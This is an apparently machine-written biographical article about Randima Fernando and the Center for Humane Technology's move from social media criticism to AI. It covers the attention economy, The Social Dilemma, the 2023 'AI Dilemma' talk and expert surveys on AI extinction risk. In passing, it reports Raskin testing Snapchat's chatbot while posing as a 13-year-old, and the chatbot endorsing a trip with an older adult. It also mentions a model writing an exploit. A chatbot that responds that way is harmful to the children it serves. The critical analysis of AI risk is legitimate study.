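# Randima Fernando and the Center for Humane Technology's Move from Social Media to AI

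## How did Randima Fernando come to co-found the Center for Humane Technology?

Randima Fernando, who goes by Randy, is a Sri Lankan-born technologist and nonprofit manager. He co-founded the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. CHT, a US nonprofit that launched publicly in February 2018, works to align technology with people's interests. It became known for criticizing social media, especially through the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020), and turned to artificial intelligence around the time of a 2023 talk called "The AI Dilemma". Fernando ran CHT's operations in its first years and was executive director from 2020 to 2022.

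Few people outside the field know Fernando's name. Harris, a former Google designer, gave most of the talks and the testimony to Congress, and Raskin, who invented the infinite scroll, became the center's second public face. Introducing Fernando on the center's 2026 podcast episode *What Do We Mean by Humane Tech?*, Raskin said that listeners knew the other two founders better and that Fernando had been "behind the scenes" at every major moment. Raskin is a colleague, so his account needs some checking. Most of the available evidence about Fernando's early role at CHT comes from Fernando's own interviews and résumé, plus a few tax filings.

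### The attention economy

CHT began by criticizing the attention economy, the business of capturing people's attention and making money from it, mostly by selling it to advertisers. In *A Supercomputer Pointed At Your Brain*, Fernando and Thomas Hübl, who convenes a yearly summit on collective trauma, explain how this business works. The product is free to users because advertisers pay for the chance to influence what users do next. The company's income therefore depends on how much attention it has to sell, which it measures by engagement (clicks, likes, shares and minutes on the site). Software then picks posts for each user based on what that user has reacted to before, and the feed narrows over time. Fernando also claims that outrage and alarm draw more clicks than balanced material does.

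Companies also compete for users' time. There are only so many hours in a day, as Harris told a conference that Fortune (2018) covered, so an hour spent on one company's product is unavailable to its rivals. Fernando gives the example of TikTok. Once its very short videos began to take users from YouTube and Instagram, both had to offer short videos too. In Mind & Life Podcast's *Randy Fernando* (2022), he calls this a multipolar trap, or "race to the bottom", in which each competitor must join a harmful race or lose, though all would be better off if none did. The companies can keep racing because much of the harm falls on other people, often poorer people and children.

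Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, told CHT's podcast that he had noticed recommendations drifting towards extreme content and had proposed several other algorithms with help from seven colleagues. He said management rejected each one because it cared only about watch time. This is one former employee's account, but it shows how a single measure can override all other concerns, which is the step in the argument that outsiders can least easily observe.

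Much of the case depends on Fernando's claim that clicks don't reliably show what people want, which companies tend to dispute. He gives the example of a car crash. Drivers nearly always look at one, so a machine trained only on their glances would treat crashes as something people want and fill the world with them. He would prefer products that ask users what they came to do, but he doubts that a company that depends on advertising can afford to build them, because users would leave sooner. The analogy shows that people don't always want what they look at, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Many people who spend an evening watching videos intended to do so.

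Advertising does not fully explain the competition for attention either. Fortune's 2018 list of the companies involved included Netflix, which at the time sold subscriptions and carried no ads. A company that needs subscribers to renew every month also has reason to want their time, so a change of business model might weaken the incentive without removing it.

### Time Well Spent

Harris first made the argument inside Google, which had bought his start-up, Apture, in 2011. In February 2013 he shared a 141-slide presentation, "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention", with a few colleagues. Tens of thousands of Google employees eventually looked at it. The slides urged Google, Apple and Facebook to take responsibility for how much of their lives people spent on their phones. CHT's own history, as given in Giving Compass' *Center for Humane Technology*, starts with this presentation.

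The campaign that grew out of it, Time Well Spent, called for products that serve users' goals rather than increase their screen time. Harris created it with James Williams and Joe Edelman. Williams had spent more than ten years at Google and won its highest internal award for work on advertising products, according to the Oxford Internet Institute, where he later did research. He dated the founding to 2014 and insisted, in Seattle Pacific University's *James Williams ’05*, that the campaign was "extremely pro-technology". Edelman had designed measures of success for the hospitality site Couchsurfing and supplied much of the campaign's research. His biography on the Alignment Forum describes Time Well Spent as a family of survey-based metrics, which rely on what users report about their time rather than on a count of minutes. In the 2016 *Atlantic* profile that getAbstract's *The Binge Breaker*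 reproduces in part, Harris said he wanted a "Hippocratic oath" for software designers, along with new ratings and certification standards.

Accounts of these years differ on small points. Some date Harris's departure from Google to December 2015, others to 2016. The Institute for New Economic Thinking credits Harris with the phrase "time well spent", while RadicalxChange's *Joe Edelman* credits Edelman.

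The phrase reached its largest audience through Facebook, one of the campaign's targets. On 11 January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced changes to the site and wrote that he wanted the time people spent there to be "time well spent". Six days later Newton discussed this in The Verge, in *‘Time well spent’ is shaping up to be tech’s next big debate*, and described the campaign's goal as reversing a "digital attention crisis". The success was awkward for the campaigners because Facebook could adopt the slogan, keep selling advertising and decide for itself which time counted as well spent. Fernando later worried that the word "humane" had the same weakness. He told the Mind & Life Podcast that mindfulness had lost its substance once it came to mean just nice or kind, and that CHT had tried to define humane technology tightly enough to make it "harder to greenwash".

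### From NVIDIA to Mindful Schools

No available source places Fernando in the campaign between 2014 and 2016, when he was working on something else. His mother had taught him Buddhism and meditation, and his father, an electrical engineer, had taught him to program when he was eight. Both come up in nearly every interview he gives. He studied computer science and then computer graphics at Cornell, and in March 2002 he joined the graphics chip maker NVIDIA.

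He stayed for a little over seven years, first in charge of developer education and then as a product manager for programming tools. According to his résumé, he co-wrote *The Cg Tutorial* (2003) with Mark Kilgard, edited *GPU Gems* (2004) and was series editor of *GPU Gems 2* (2005) during that time, though biographies usually credit him with writing three books. *The Cg Tutorial* taught programmers a language for controlling shading effects directly on the graphics chip. *GPU Gems 2* also covered the use of these chips for scientific computing and finance, an early step towards the general-purpose computing on which AI now runs. Fernando likes to point out that the hardware he documented went on to power the AI boom. This background gives him technical knowledge that many critics of the industry lack, but his work at the time concerned shadows and game graphics and is not evidence of his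 views on AI.

Fernando left the industry gradually. While still at NVIDIA, he joined the founding board of its charitable foundation and spent about two years volunteering for a project in Oakland that taught mindfulness to schoolchildren. In July 2009 he left NVIDIA to work for the project full time. He recalled in Awakin's *Bringing the Future Close* (2026) that his parents objected strongly and that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told him he could come back if it did not work out.

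The project became Mindful Schools. Fernando spent a year as director of operations, became co-executive director in 2010 and ran it alone from 2012 to 2017. The "seven years" mentioned in his biographies are counted from 2010. By his own figures, the staff grew from 4 people to 20 and the budget tenfold to about $4 million, with more than 90% of income earned rather than donated. Much of the teaching reached children indirectly, through educators who took its online courses.

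Fernando says Mindful Schools had reached nearly a million children and 20,000 teachers by 2017. Later biographies give totals of 30,000 educators in 2021, 40,000 in 2022 and 70,000 by 2026, along with "millions" of children, and readers could easily mistake these for totals from his tenure. His figure for children presumably rests on an estimate of how many pupils each trained teacher went on to teach. GreatNonprofits lists 11,000 people on the introductory mindfulness course and 5,000 on the curriculum course in the 2017 financial year.

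Fernando was already working on how to train attention in these years. In 2011–12 Mindful Schools and the University of California, Davis ran a randomised study with 937 children and 47 teachers in three Oakland public schools. Fernando wrote up the study and reported that four hours of instruction produced statistically significant gains in paying attention and taking part in class, compared with a control group. He was not a neutral party to that result. Still, his years of trying to help children concentrate at school gave him an obvious reason to care about companies that were competing for people's attention.

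### How Fernando joined Harris

Fernando thinks he met Harris in 2015. He told Hübl that he saw the attention economy as a problem then but did not see its effects on democracy "all the way through", and he made the same admission in the 2026 Awakin call. CHT now presents distraction, polarisation and the loss of shared truth as links in one chain, but Fernando saw the later links only once he was doing the work.

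Nothing suggests that the two men worked together over the next two years. In 2017 Fernando wrote to ask what Harris was doing. Harris had just appeared in a *60 Minutes* episode on "brain hacking", which CBS aired on 9 April. He replied that he needed help organising all the energy it had generated. Fernando had been hoping for a quieter life. He began as a volunteer and took on more each week, much as he had with Mindful Schools, until he decided that he could do more by committing fully.

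According to his résumé, Fernando became CHT's chief operating officer in July 2017, seven months before the public had heard of CHT. Two interviews also point to 2017. In September 2022 he said he had worked with Harris for more than five years, and he later told Hübl he had been at CHT for six. The conversation with Hübl seems to be the one released in April 2024 as a podcast, Point of Relation's *Randima Fernando* (2024), but it opens as a session of Hübl's summit and so was probably recorded in 2023.

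Cause IQ, which compiles data on nonprofits, gives 2017 as the year CHT formed, and the tax authorities granted its exemption in 2018. CHT's first return, in the filings that ProPublica's *Center For Humane Technology* collects, covers the financial year to June 2018. It lists Harris as president and executive director, paid $81,000, along with an unpaid treasurer and an unpaid secretary, but not Fernando. The next year's return lists Fernando as chief operating officer, paid $137,900. His 2017 start date therefore rests on his word. The first return doesn't refute it, since the form covers officers, directors and the better-paid staff, and could easily have left out someone who had gradually become involved as a volunteer.

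In November 2017, Stanford eCorner's *An Arms Race for Your Attention* (2017) still introduced Harris as co-founder and director of Time Well Spent, and Fortune did the same as late as March 2018. Fernando must therefore have spent his first months working under the older name, or at least alongside it. Yet he lists no separate post at Time Well Spent, and no document found from before 2018 describes a specific task he did for the campaign. The only account of his early work is his own recollection that he helped Harris organise.

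### The launch in 2018

The Center launched publicly on 4 February 2018, when Bowles (2018) broke the story in the New York Times with *Early Facebook and Google Employees Form Coalition to Fight What They Built*. Bowles described Harris as the group's head and named six others, including Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor, and Justin Rosenstein, who created Facebook's Like button, but not Fernando or Raskin. The joint press release, Common Sense Media's *Common Sense Partners with the Center for Humane Technology* (2018), mentions only Harris and McNamee as leaders, and Entrepreneur identified Harris as executive director and co-founder.

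The omission probably reflects how the center presented itself more than who did the work. "We were on the inside," Harris told Bowles, and the story worked because repentant Facebook and Google people were telling it. Fernando had been a manager at a chip company and a mindfulness charity, so his background added little to that story, however much of the organising he did.

CHT ran its first campaign, Truth About Tech, jointly with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media. The campaign was modeled on antismoking drives and pressed companies to make their products less intrusive and less addictive for children. It was to be funded with $7 million from Common Sense and money that CHT would raise, along with $50 million in donated media and airtime, and it aimed to reach 55,000 public schools. CHT also promised a "Ledger of Harms", a website to show engineers what their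 products might do to people and how to build healthier ones. It backed a US Senate bill to fund research on technology and children's health, and a California bill to require automated accounts to identify themselves.

The launch focused mainly on children, but CHT's stated aims were already wider. On its website, CHT warned that a race for attention was "eroding the pillars of our society", and it counted democracy among those pillars. So by early 2018 CHT was publicly making the connection that Fernando says he had missed three years earlier.

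Whether Fernando counts as a co-founder depends on whether CHT was a new organization in 2018 or a new name for an existing campaign. CHT names Harris, Raskin and Fernando as its founders. Edelman's biographies call him a co-founder too, because CHT was "then called" Time Well Spent. If CHT is the same campaign renamed, Edelman and Williams have a better claim than Fernando, who joined about three years after it began. If it is a separate nonprofit for which the campaign laid the groundwork, as CHT maintains, Fernando was there while it took shape. He ran operations as its income rose from about $894,000 in its first financial year to $2.9 million in its second. The title seems fair for that work, although Harris, Williams and Edelman were making the argument about attention before he joined.

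## What did Fernando do while the center campaigned against social media?

Between 2018 and 2022, Fernando mostly managed the Center for Humane Technology while Harris spoke for it. Tax returns collected by ProPublica list Fernando as executive director for the three years ending in June 2022. Harris, who had held that title before him, became president.

| Year to June | Fernando's title | Income | Spending |
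|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Chief operating officer | $2.9 million | $1.9 million |
| 2020 | Executive director | $5.2 million | $3.4 million |
| 2021 | Executive director | $3.5 million | $3.0 million |
| 2022 | Executive director | $2.3 million | $3.4 million |
| 2023 | Training lead | $9.5 million | $3.3 million |

The date he stepped down is less clear. The notes to the Center for Humane Technology's April 2022 podcast episode *What Is Humane Technology?* still give his title as executive director. The next tax return lists Harris in the post, and CHT now describes Fernando as a former executive director. The return for the year to June 2024 gives Fernando the title again, but this is probably a mistake, since no biography or interview mentions a second term.

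Fernando ran a small organization. In the year to June 2021, CHT had 15 employees and 25 volunteers, according to the tax return he signed, which the nonprofit-data site Civic Intelligence reproduces. It spent almost as much on outside services as on its own staff, and even Raskin worked as a contractor, for $140,000. CHT spent only $1,345 on direct lobbying that year, so it was trying to influence opinion far more than particular bills. Spending stayed fairly level under Fernando, but income more than halved, and in his last year as director CHT ran a deficit of about $1 million, which it covered from its reserves.

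There is very little evidence of what Fernando did from day to day. Some comes from a job advertisement that Paul Fernhout copied to a free-software mailing list in *Job opportunity* (2022). According to the advertisement, the person in charge of CHT's online course would report to Fernando and work closely with him. CHT's other programs in these years included a podcast, a toolkit for young people and advice to government officials, among them the drafters of California's Age Appropriate Design Code. CHT's *2022 Impact Highlights* (2022) credits all this work to a team that had shrunk to ten people, but does not specify who did what.

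### The Social Dilemma

The director Jeff Orlowski had made documentaries about melting glaciers and dying coral before he began talking to Harris and CHT. His film about social media, *The Social Dilemma*, premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2020 and was released on Netflix on 9 September. It combines interviews with a drama about Ben, a teenager whose feed draws him into an extremist movement.

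Fernando appears only briefly in Scraps from the Loft's transcript of *The Social Dilemma* (2020). Harris rehearses a presentation and asks whether it feels good, and Fernando replies, "Very good. Yeah." Later, in his one short interview passage, Fernando argues that the most dangerous part of the problem is how fast the technology improves. He says processing power has grown "about a trillion times" since the 1960s, while cars have become roughly twice as fast and human brains have not evolved at all. Harris then completes the argument by asking who will win when thousands of engineers and their supercomputers have different goals from the person looking at the screen.

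The trillion figure appears to come from compounding. In his 2022 interview with the Mind & Life Podcast, Fernando gave the same figure alongside Moore's law, which he stated as a doubling every 18 months. Sixty years at that rate is 40 doublings, or a factor of about 1.1 trillion. A doubling every two years, the more usual version, would give 30 doublings and a factor of about a billion. The argument also depends on computing power turning into power over people. A video does not become harder to resist in proportion to the speed of the chip, so neither factor measures that power.

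The film was already partly about AI. Harris tells viewers that people imagine the Terminator and miss that AI "already runs today's world". Jeff Seibert, a former Twitter executive, explains that engineers give the computer a goal, and it learns which posts, in which order, keep people on the product longer. He adds that no one really understands how it does this. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil rejects the idea that AI could also fix the resulting misinformation because, she says, Google has no better proxy for truth than a click.

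The drama makes this harder to understand. One actor plays three AIs, in charge of engagement, growth and advertising, who stand in a control room and discuss how to win Ben back. Santa Clara University's *The Social Dilemma is a half missed opportunity* objects that viewers might not realize these men are software. That is a serious fault, because the experts in the film say a system can do harm without anyone intending it, while the drama shows three schemers who do intend it.

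Other critics disliked the choice of speakers. Pranav Malhotra argued in Slate that the film neglected scholars who had been criticizing the platforms for years. Elizabeth Pankova wrote in the New Republic that little of its information was new, though she thought the insiders' remorse made it effective. The complaint about speakers is fair in that Harris gets by far the most time, but the film also includes outside critics, among them O'Neil, the scholar Shoshana Zuboff and Cynthia Wong, formerly of Human Rights Watch. Fernando had never worked for a social media company, so he was not an insider, but he does not fit among the outside critics either.

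Netflix reported that 38 million households watched the film in its first 28 days. At the time it counted a household after two minutes of viewing, so the figure includes households that only started the film. The larger figure of 100 million comes from CHT. Its 2022 job advertisement said "an estimated 100 million viewers", and its later *For Technologists* omits "estimated". Fernando adds on his own website that the viewers were in 190 countries, roughly the number where Netflix operates. His CHT biography more cautiously credits the 100 million to the film, the podcast and "many other initiatives" together. CHT has not explained how it made the estimate.

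The film brought CHT attention. In the year of the Netflix release, CHT earned $400,430 in speaking fees, presumably mostly from Harris's talks. Its total program income the year before was $51,500.

### The humane technology course

Fernando's clearest contribution in these years was a free online course, *Foundations of Humane Technology*, which opened to the public in March 2022. CHT had spent more than a year on it and tested it on hundreds of volunteers, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *A new online course for professionals shaping tomorrow's technology*. In the podcast episode that introduced the course, Harris described the general problem, a "wisdom gap" between how complex the world's problems are and how well people can understand them, and Fernando then presented the course. He oversaw it as executive director, and his title of training lead suggests that he kept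 this part of the job when he gave up the rest. But many people worked on the material, and it isn't clear which parts he wrote.

The course teaches six principles, which Fernando listed in the 2022 interview: respect human nature, minimize harmful consequences, center values, build shared understanding, support fairness and justice, and help people and communities thrive. These are broad enough for almost any company to endorse, but they become more specific when CHT contrasts them with the habits it wants engineers to drop. For example, a team that follows the first principle can't treat engagement as proof of what users want, and has to consider whether its design exploits a known weakness such as confirmation bias. Shared understanding is meant to replace ever finer personalization as a goal.

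By December 2022 the course had more than 13,000 registrants from 139 countries, including people at Meta and Apple, and an average rating of 4.6 out of 5. The Center for Humane Technology's *Foundations of Humane Technology* advertises that 99% of graduates recommend the course. That figure excludes people who dropped out, and CHT does not say how many finished the eight modules. WIRED's *Can an Online Course Help Big Tech Find Its Soul?* described it as a class for "Silicon Valley's disillusioned workers", who would probably have needed less persuading than their managers, and no product is known to have changed because of the course.

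Fernando's own theory gives a reason to expect little from training alone. If competition traps companies in a race for attention, an engineer who has learned to respect users still works for a firm that loses money by respecting them. Fernando accepted much of this in his conversation with Hübl. He said that measures succeed in the present economy only if they affect price, and he counted the course among them because it lowers the cost of working out how to build a better product. He also admitted that *The Social Dilemma* had little direct effect on companies' income, since few people left the platforms. He expected the film to work more slowly, by persuading legislators to create penalties, which would lead to lawsuits and make the companies pay for the harm.

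### How feeds cause harm

Fernando thinks people focus too much on addiction and miss what follows from it. He and Hübl describe a sequence in which platforms mistake what people click on for what they want, feeds become narrower, outrage spreads, and people eventually can no longer act together. Researchers have tested some of these steps much better than others.

Fernando illustrates the mistake about clicks with an AI that sees drivers stare at car crashes and concludes that they want more of them. A team led by Smitha Milli tested something close to this on Twitter in a study published in 2025. The researchers compared the posts that the platform's algorithm picked for each user with the newest posts from the accounts that person followed, and asked users what they thought of both. The algorithm favored angry political posts that attacked the other side. Users did not prefer the political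 posts it picked, but they slightly preferred its picks overall. Fernando therefore seems to be right about political posts, but his example fits the feed as a whole poorly.

To show that feeds narrow, he suggests swapping phones with a friend of different politics and comparing feeds. The two feeds will certainly differ, but that does not show that either has narrowed or that the algorithm caused the difference, because the friends also chose to follow different accounts. In the film, Chaslot, the former YouTube engineer, describes an algorithm that looks for "rabbit holes" and keeps recommending whatever a viewer falls into. Annie Chen and colleagues tracked Americans' viewing in 2020 and found that extremist channels were watched mostly by people who already held resentful views and often subscribed to the channels. YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, so Chaslot may have been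 right about the earlier system.

On outrage, Fernando points to political campaigns that test different headlines and find that the most divisive ones bring in the most clicks and sign-ups. Citizens then grow more hostile as they read them. Two large experiments are relevant to this last step. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms but became no less polarized. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported an experiment on X in which they moved only the most hostile political posts up or down people's feeds. Within ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming colder when the posts were moved up and warmer when they were moved down. The two results are compatible because a chronological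 feed can still be full of hostile posts. Together they suggest that hostile content does some harm and that switching off the algorithm is not enough to remove it.

The last step matters most to Fernando and has the least support. He argues that a distracted and divided public cannot agree on how to respond to problems such as climate change. Harris makes a similar argument in the film, saying the existential threat is technology's ability to bring out the worst in society. The worry is reasonable, but governments were failing to agree on emissions long before Facebook had a news feed, and no experiment could easily separate the effect of feeds from everything else that divides a country.

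### Children, Facebook's reply and the courts

Fernando separately argues that bright screens and fast videos accustom children to more stimulation than their bodies evolved for, and that children learn to perform for likes as naturally as they learn how gravity works. The film makes the stronger claim that social media caused a rise in self-harm and suicide. In it, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt says that hospital admissions for self-harm rose 62% among older teenage girls and 189% among younger ones from around 2010.

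These numbers are alarming, but two trends can rise together without one causing the other. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Experiments on adults also find small effects. In a 2025 study by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, people who left Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election reported feeling 0.06 standard deviations better than people who left for one week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.04. A small average effect can still hide serious harm to a minority, which is what a parent or a court would care about.

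Facebook answered the film in October 2020 with a list of seven errors. It complained that the filmmakers had interviewed nobody currently working at the companies and had made social media a scapegoat for difficult social problems. It added that most of what people see on Facebook is not political. The company cited its 2018 changes to the feed as evidence that it did not simply maximize use. Zuckerberg had announced those changes in the language of Time Well Spent, and they had cut time on the site by 50 million hours a day.

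That last point looked worse after 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, released internal documents in which the company's researchers warned that the 2018 changes were rewarding angry and divisive posts. Harris and Raskin interviewed her at length on CHT's podcast. The documents are better evidence for CHT's case than anything in the film, since they record what the company knew. They also show that time on site is too crude a measure, because Facebook had reduced it while making the feed angrier.

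The lawsuits that Fernando hoped for have since reached juries. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. A day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their products and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had started using them as a child. The Los Angeles verdict concerned harm to one person, so it can't settle what social media does to teenagers in general. Fernando's theory also requires penalties large enough to change the price of doing business, and Meta takes in more than both awards combined in a single day. But thousands of similar claims were still pending, and their combined cost could be far higher.

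## How did the center turn to AI, and what part did Fernando play?

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) turned to AI in early 2023. According to its *The AI Dilemma*, people working in the industry had come to it with their concerns. *The AI Dilemma* doesn't name them and dates their approach to the spring, but Harris and Raskin were already giving a talk on the subject on 9 March and had by then spoken to dozens of AI safety researchers, so the insiders probably came in the winter. Harris compared their approach to a call from Robert Oppenheimer in 1944 about something called the Manhattan Project.

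Harris and Raskin presented the talk "The AI Dilemma" to heads of institutions and major media organizations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023). The center released a recording as a podcast episode on 24 March, ten days after OpenAI launched GPT-4.

No evidence has turned up that Fernando helped to prepare it. The transcript published by The Singju Post does not mention him, and CHT uses only "we" in its accounts. Fernando recommended it to listeners of the Buddhist magazine Lion's Roar as "an excellent presentation from my fellow co-founders". CHT was a small organization and he was its training lead at the time, so he may well have commented on drafts, but that is a guess.

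### What Harris and Raskin argued

The pair called the AI that ranks social media posts humanity's "first contact" with AI, and generative AI, which produces text, images and code, its "second contact". Harris said humanity had lost the first time because people judged social media by its real benefits and missed the race for attention behind them. By the time they noticed, teenagers without an account were socially excluded, and journalists and politicians depended on the platforms. Harris called this entanglement, and he wanted to act before generative AI became entangled with society too.

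This argument about timing holds up even if social media did not cause everything Harris blamed on it, which included the "breakdown of democracy". It requires only that rules become harder to impose once people depend on a product. But lawmakers also know least about a technology when it is easiest to regulate.

Raskin then gave three rules of technology. A new technology creates new responsibilities; if it confers power, it starts a race; and if nobody coordinates, the race ends in tragedy. He illustrated the first rule with the camera, which led the lawyer Louis Brandeis to argue for a right to privacy. The other two rules restate the multipolar trap from CHT's work on social media. Raskin and Harris's main example, nuclear weapons, fits the rules only loosely. Harris pointed out that only nine countries have these weapons, and gave credit to treaties and new institutions. That coordination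 came late and was never complete, but so far it has been enough, which is a less bleak outcome than the one in Raskin's third rule.

Much of the talk was about a jump in AI's abilities. Raskin explained that researchers in vision, speech and other fields had once used such different methods that they could hardly read each other's papers. The transformer, a neural network design introduced in 2017, can treat almost anything as a language, including images, sound, DNA and computer code. An advance in one field then helped all the others. The pair named the resulting systems "Gollems", after the clay figure in Jewish folklore that comes to life.

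They also argued that these systems acquire abilities nobody planned. A model keeps failing at arithmetic as its developers make it larger, then suddenly succeeds. A model trained on text in many languages, but trained to answer questions only in English, began answering them in Persian. The pair said that between January and November 2022, GPT models' ability to work out what others are thinking rose from a seven-year-old's level to almost a nine-year-old's. AI had also begun to improve AI, by generating its own training data and making code run faster. Raskin contrasted this with nuclear weapons, which do not make stronger nuclear weapons.

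Raskin was right that even experts underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2021, professional forecasters expected AI to take four years to reach 52% on a test of competition mathematics, but it passed 50% in less than one. He also showed a model finding a flaw in an email server's code and writing a program to exploit it, an ability that worried governments far more by 2026. But he was wrong to predict that 2024 would be "the last human election", after which whoever had more computing power would win. No one has shown that computing power decided an election that year.

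Other claims were careless from the start. A model's score on a few tests does not show that it has the mind of a nine-year-old. Harris said there was "no research" on aligning AI in the longer term. Later in the talk, he complained that people building AI outnumbered those working on safety by 30 to one, which means safety researchers were scarce but did exist.

Harris and Raskin were most concrete about the race to deploy AI. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, and ChatGPT took two months. Microsoft was adding its chatbot to the Windows taskbar, and Snapchat had pinned one to the top of users' chat lists. Harris predicted that companies would compete for intimacy as they had competed for attention, each wanting its chatbot to be the user's closest companion. Raskin had tested Snapchat's chatbot by posing as a 13-year-old about to go away with someone 18 years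 older. It replied that the trip sounded fun. When he mentioned having sex for the first time, it advised waiting until ready and practicing safe sex, and suggested candles. This was a single conversation staged by a critic, but the replies were alarming regardless of any theory about exponential growth.

For all these warnings, the remedies were fairly modest:

- Companies would slow the public release of large language models but carry on with research.
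- They would have to show that a model was safe, as makers of drugs and aircraft do.
- They would check who was getting access to a new model.
- They would pay for the damage if a model leaked and someone misused it, much as parents pay for what a child breaks in a supermarket.
- The heads of the AI labs would discuss the risks with safety experts on national television, as a panel of officials and scientists had done in 1983 after *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war.

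Harris expected people to object that slowing down would let China win. He and Raskin replied that public releases help China catch up, and gave the example of a Facebook model that leaked online within days of its release to researchers.

These remedies don't match the danger Harris had put first, that people might lose control of advanced AI and die out. Slower releases would protect children on Snapchat, but a lab could still build a system it can't control if it continued its research as fast as possible, which Harris was willing to allow.

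### Did half of AI researchers fear extinction?

The talk's best-known claim was that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they cannot control AI. Harris asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing.

The number comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two major machine learning conferences, and 738 responded. It asked a random subset how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Only 162 people answered this question, and their median answer was 10%.

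Harris therefore had the right number but described it badly. He left out disempowerment, where people survive but no longer have any say. He also presented 162 people as the whole field, although sampling error alone could move a result of 50% by about eight percentage points either way. And he used the wording that produced the higher answer. When AI Impacts asked another 149 researchers about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, the median was 5%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. AI Impacts suggested the difference came from noise, or from people's tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one.

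A larger survey in late 2023 produced the same medians (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Median in 2022 (answers) | Median in 2023 (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Human inability to control AI | 10% (162) | 10% (661) |
| AI advances in general | 5% (149) | 5% (1,321) |
| AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | 5% (655) |

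Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the wording. Harris's "half" was therefore still accurate in a sample four times as large, but only for the question about control.

The repeat does not show that the researchers are right. Grace and colleagues warn that expertise in AI is not expertise in forecasting, and cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a million-fold depending on how the question was asked. The airplane comparison has the same problem, because aircraft engineers can base a failure rate on tests and past crashes, while the AI researchers were guessing about systems that did not exist. The question Harris used also set no time limit.

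The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, so worried researchers might have been more likely to take part. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who started the survey reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median of 5%. That is a good defense of the 5% figure, but Harris used the 10% one. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich criticized the way the survey framed its questions about extinction.

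A team at University College London has since surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether the public debate reflects their views (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, answered the question in her title with "Our survey suggests not". Grace replies that only 4% of the people the London team contacted took part. But the two surveys need not conflict, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about deepfakes. In Grace's 2023 survey, 86% of those asked thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

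### The critics

The technology journalist Steven Levy attended the talk and attacked it that March in a WIRED article titled "How to Start an AI Panic". The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* reports that he compared its tone to *Reefer Madness*, the lurid 1930s anti-marijuana film. Levy agreed that companies should release AI thoughtfully, but found it "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse" (quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*).

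Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, went further in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She accused Harris and Raskin of repeating the faults of *The Social Dilemma* by treating software as a monster and stating as fact that it causes complicated social harms. She called the survey claim false. She noted from the published data that few people had answered the question, and cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's count of just 81 who gave 10% or more. She also objected that AI Impacts took money from groups already worried about AI.

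Her complaint about the sample was fair when she made it, though the 2023 survey has weakened it. Her complaint about the monsters is stronger. Harris said the "Gollems" had no goals of their own, but he and Raskin also called them aliens. They also told a parable in which an AI learns to fish and then fishes every species to extinction, which an audience would probably remember better than Harris's disclaimer.

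Weiss-Blatt also called Harris's work "Panic-as-a-Business". CHT's income roughly quadrupled in the financial year of the talk, which ended in June 2023. But that year had begun eight months before the talk, and the totals don't show why donors gave.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, later extended the criticism to a New York Times essay in which Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Harari declared, "We have summoned an alien intelligence". The three critics accept that AI poses real risks but argue that such language pushes politicians towards rules that could stifle useful inventions. They list the essay alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to destroy rogue data centers by airstrike. That comparison is fair to the essay's style but misleading about policy, since Harris and Raskin had asked in their talk for slower releases and said they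 did not want to stop research.

The closest CHT came to replying was in the talk. Harris and Raskin said that AI would bring real benefits and that they had not come to talk about an "AGI apocalypse", a takeover by AI that surpasses humans. But they cited the extinction figure near the beginning and again near the end, so Levy had reason to take the talk as a warning of apocalypse anyway. On its page about the talk, CHT does not address the critics. It reports 3.6 million views and says the talk informed briefings to governors, encouraged safety teams inside AI companies and brought terms such as "the AI race" into the mainstream. CHT gives no evidence for the effect on safety teams, and people were talking about an AI race years before 2023.

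### From a talk to a policy program

Around late 2023, Fernando told Lion's Roar that CHT was "fully focused" on using its platform, network and partnerships to address AI. Harris had already replaced him as executive director by then, and Daniel Barcay took over in 2024. Julie Guirado, who had been chief operating officer, became executive director in February 2026, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Julie Guirado*. Fernando therefore did not lead CHT at any point in its turn to AI.

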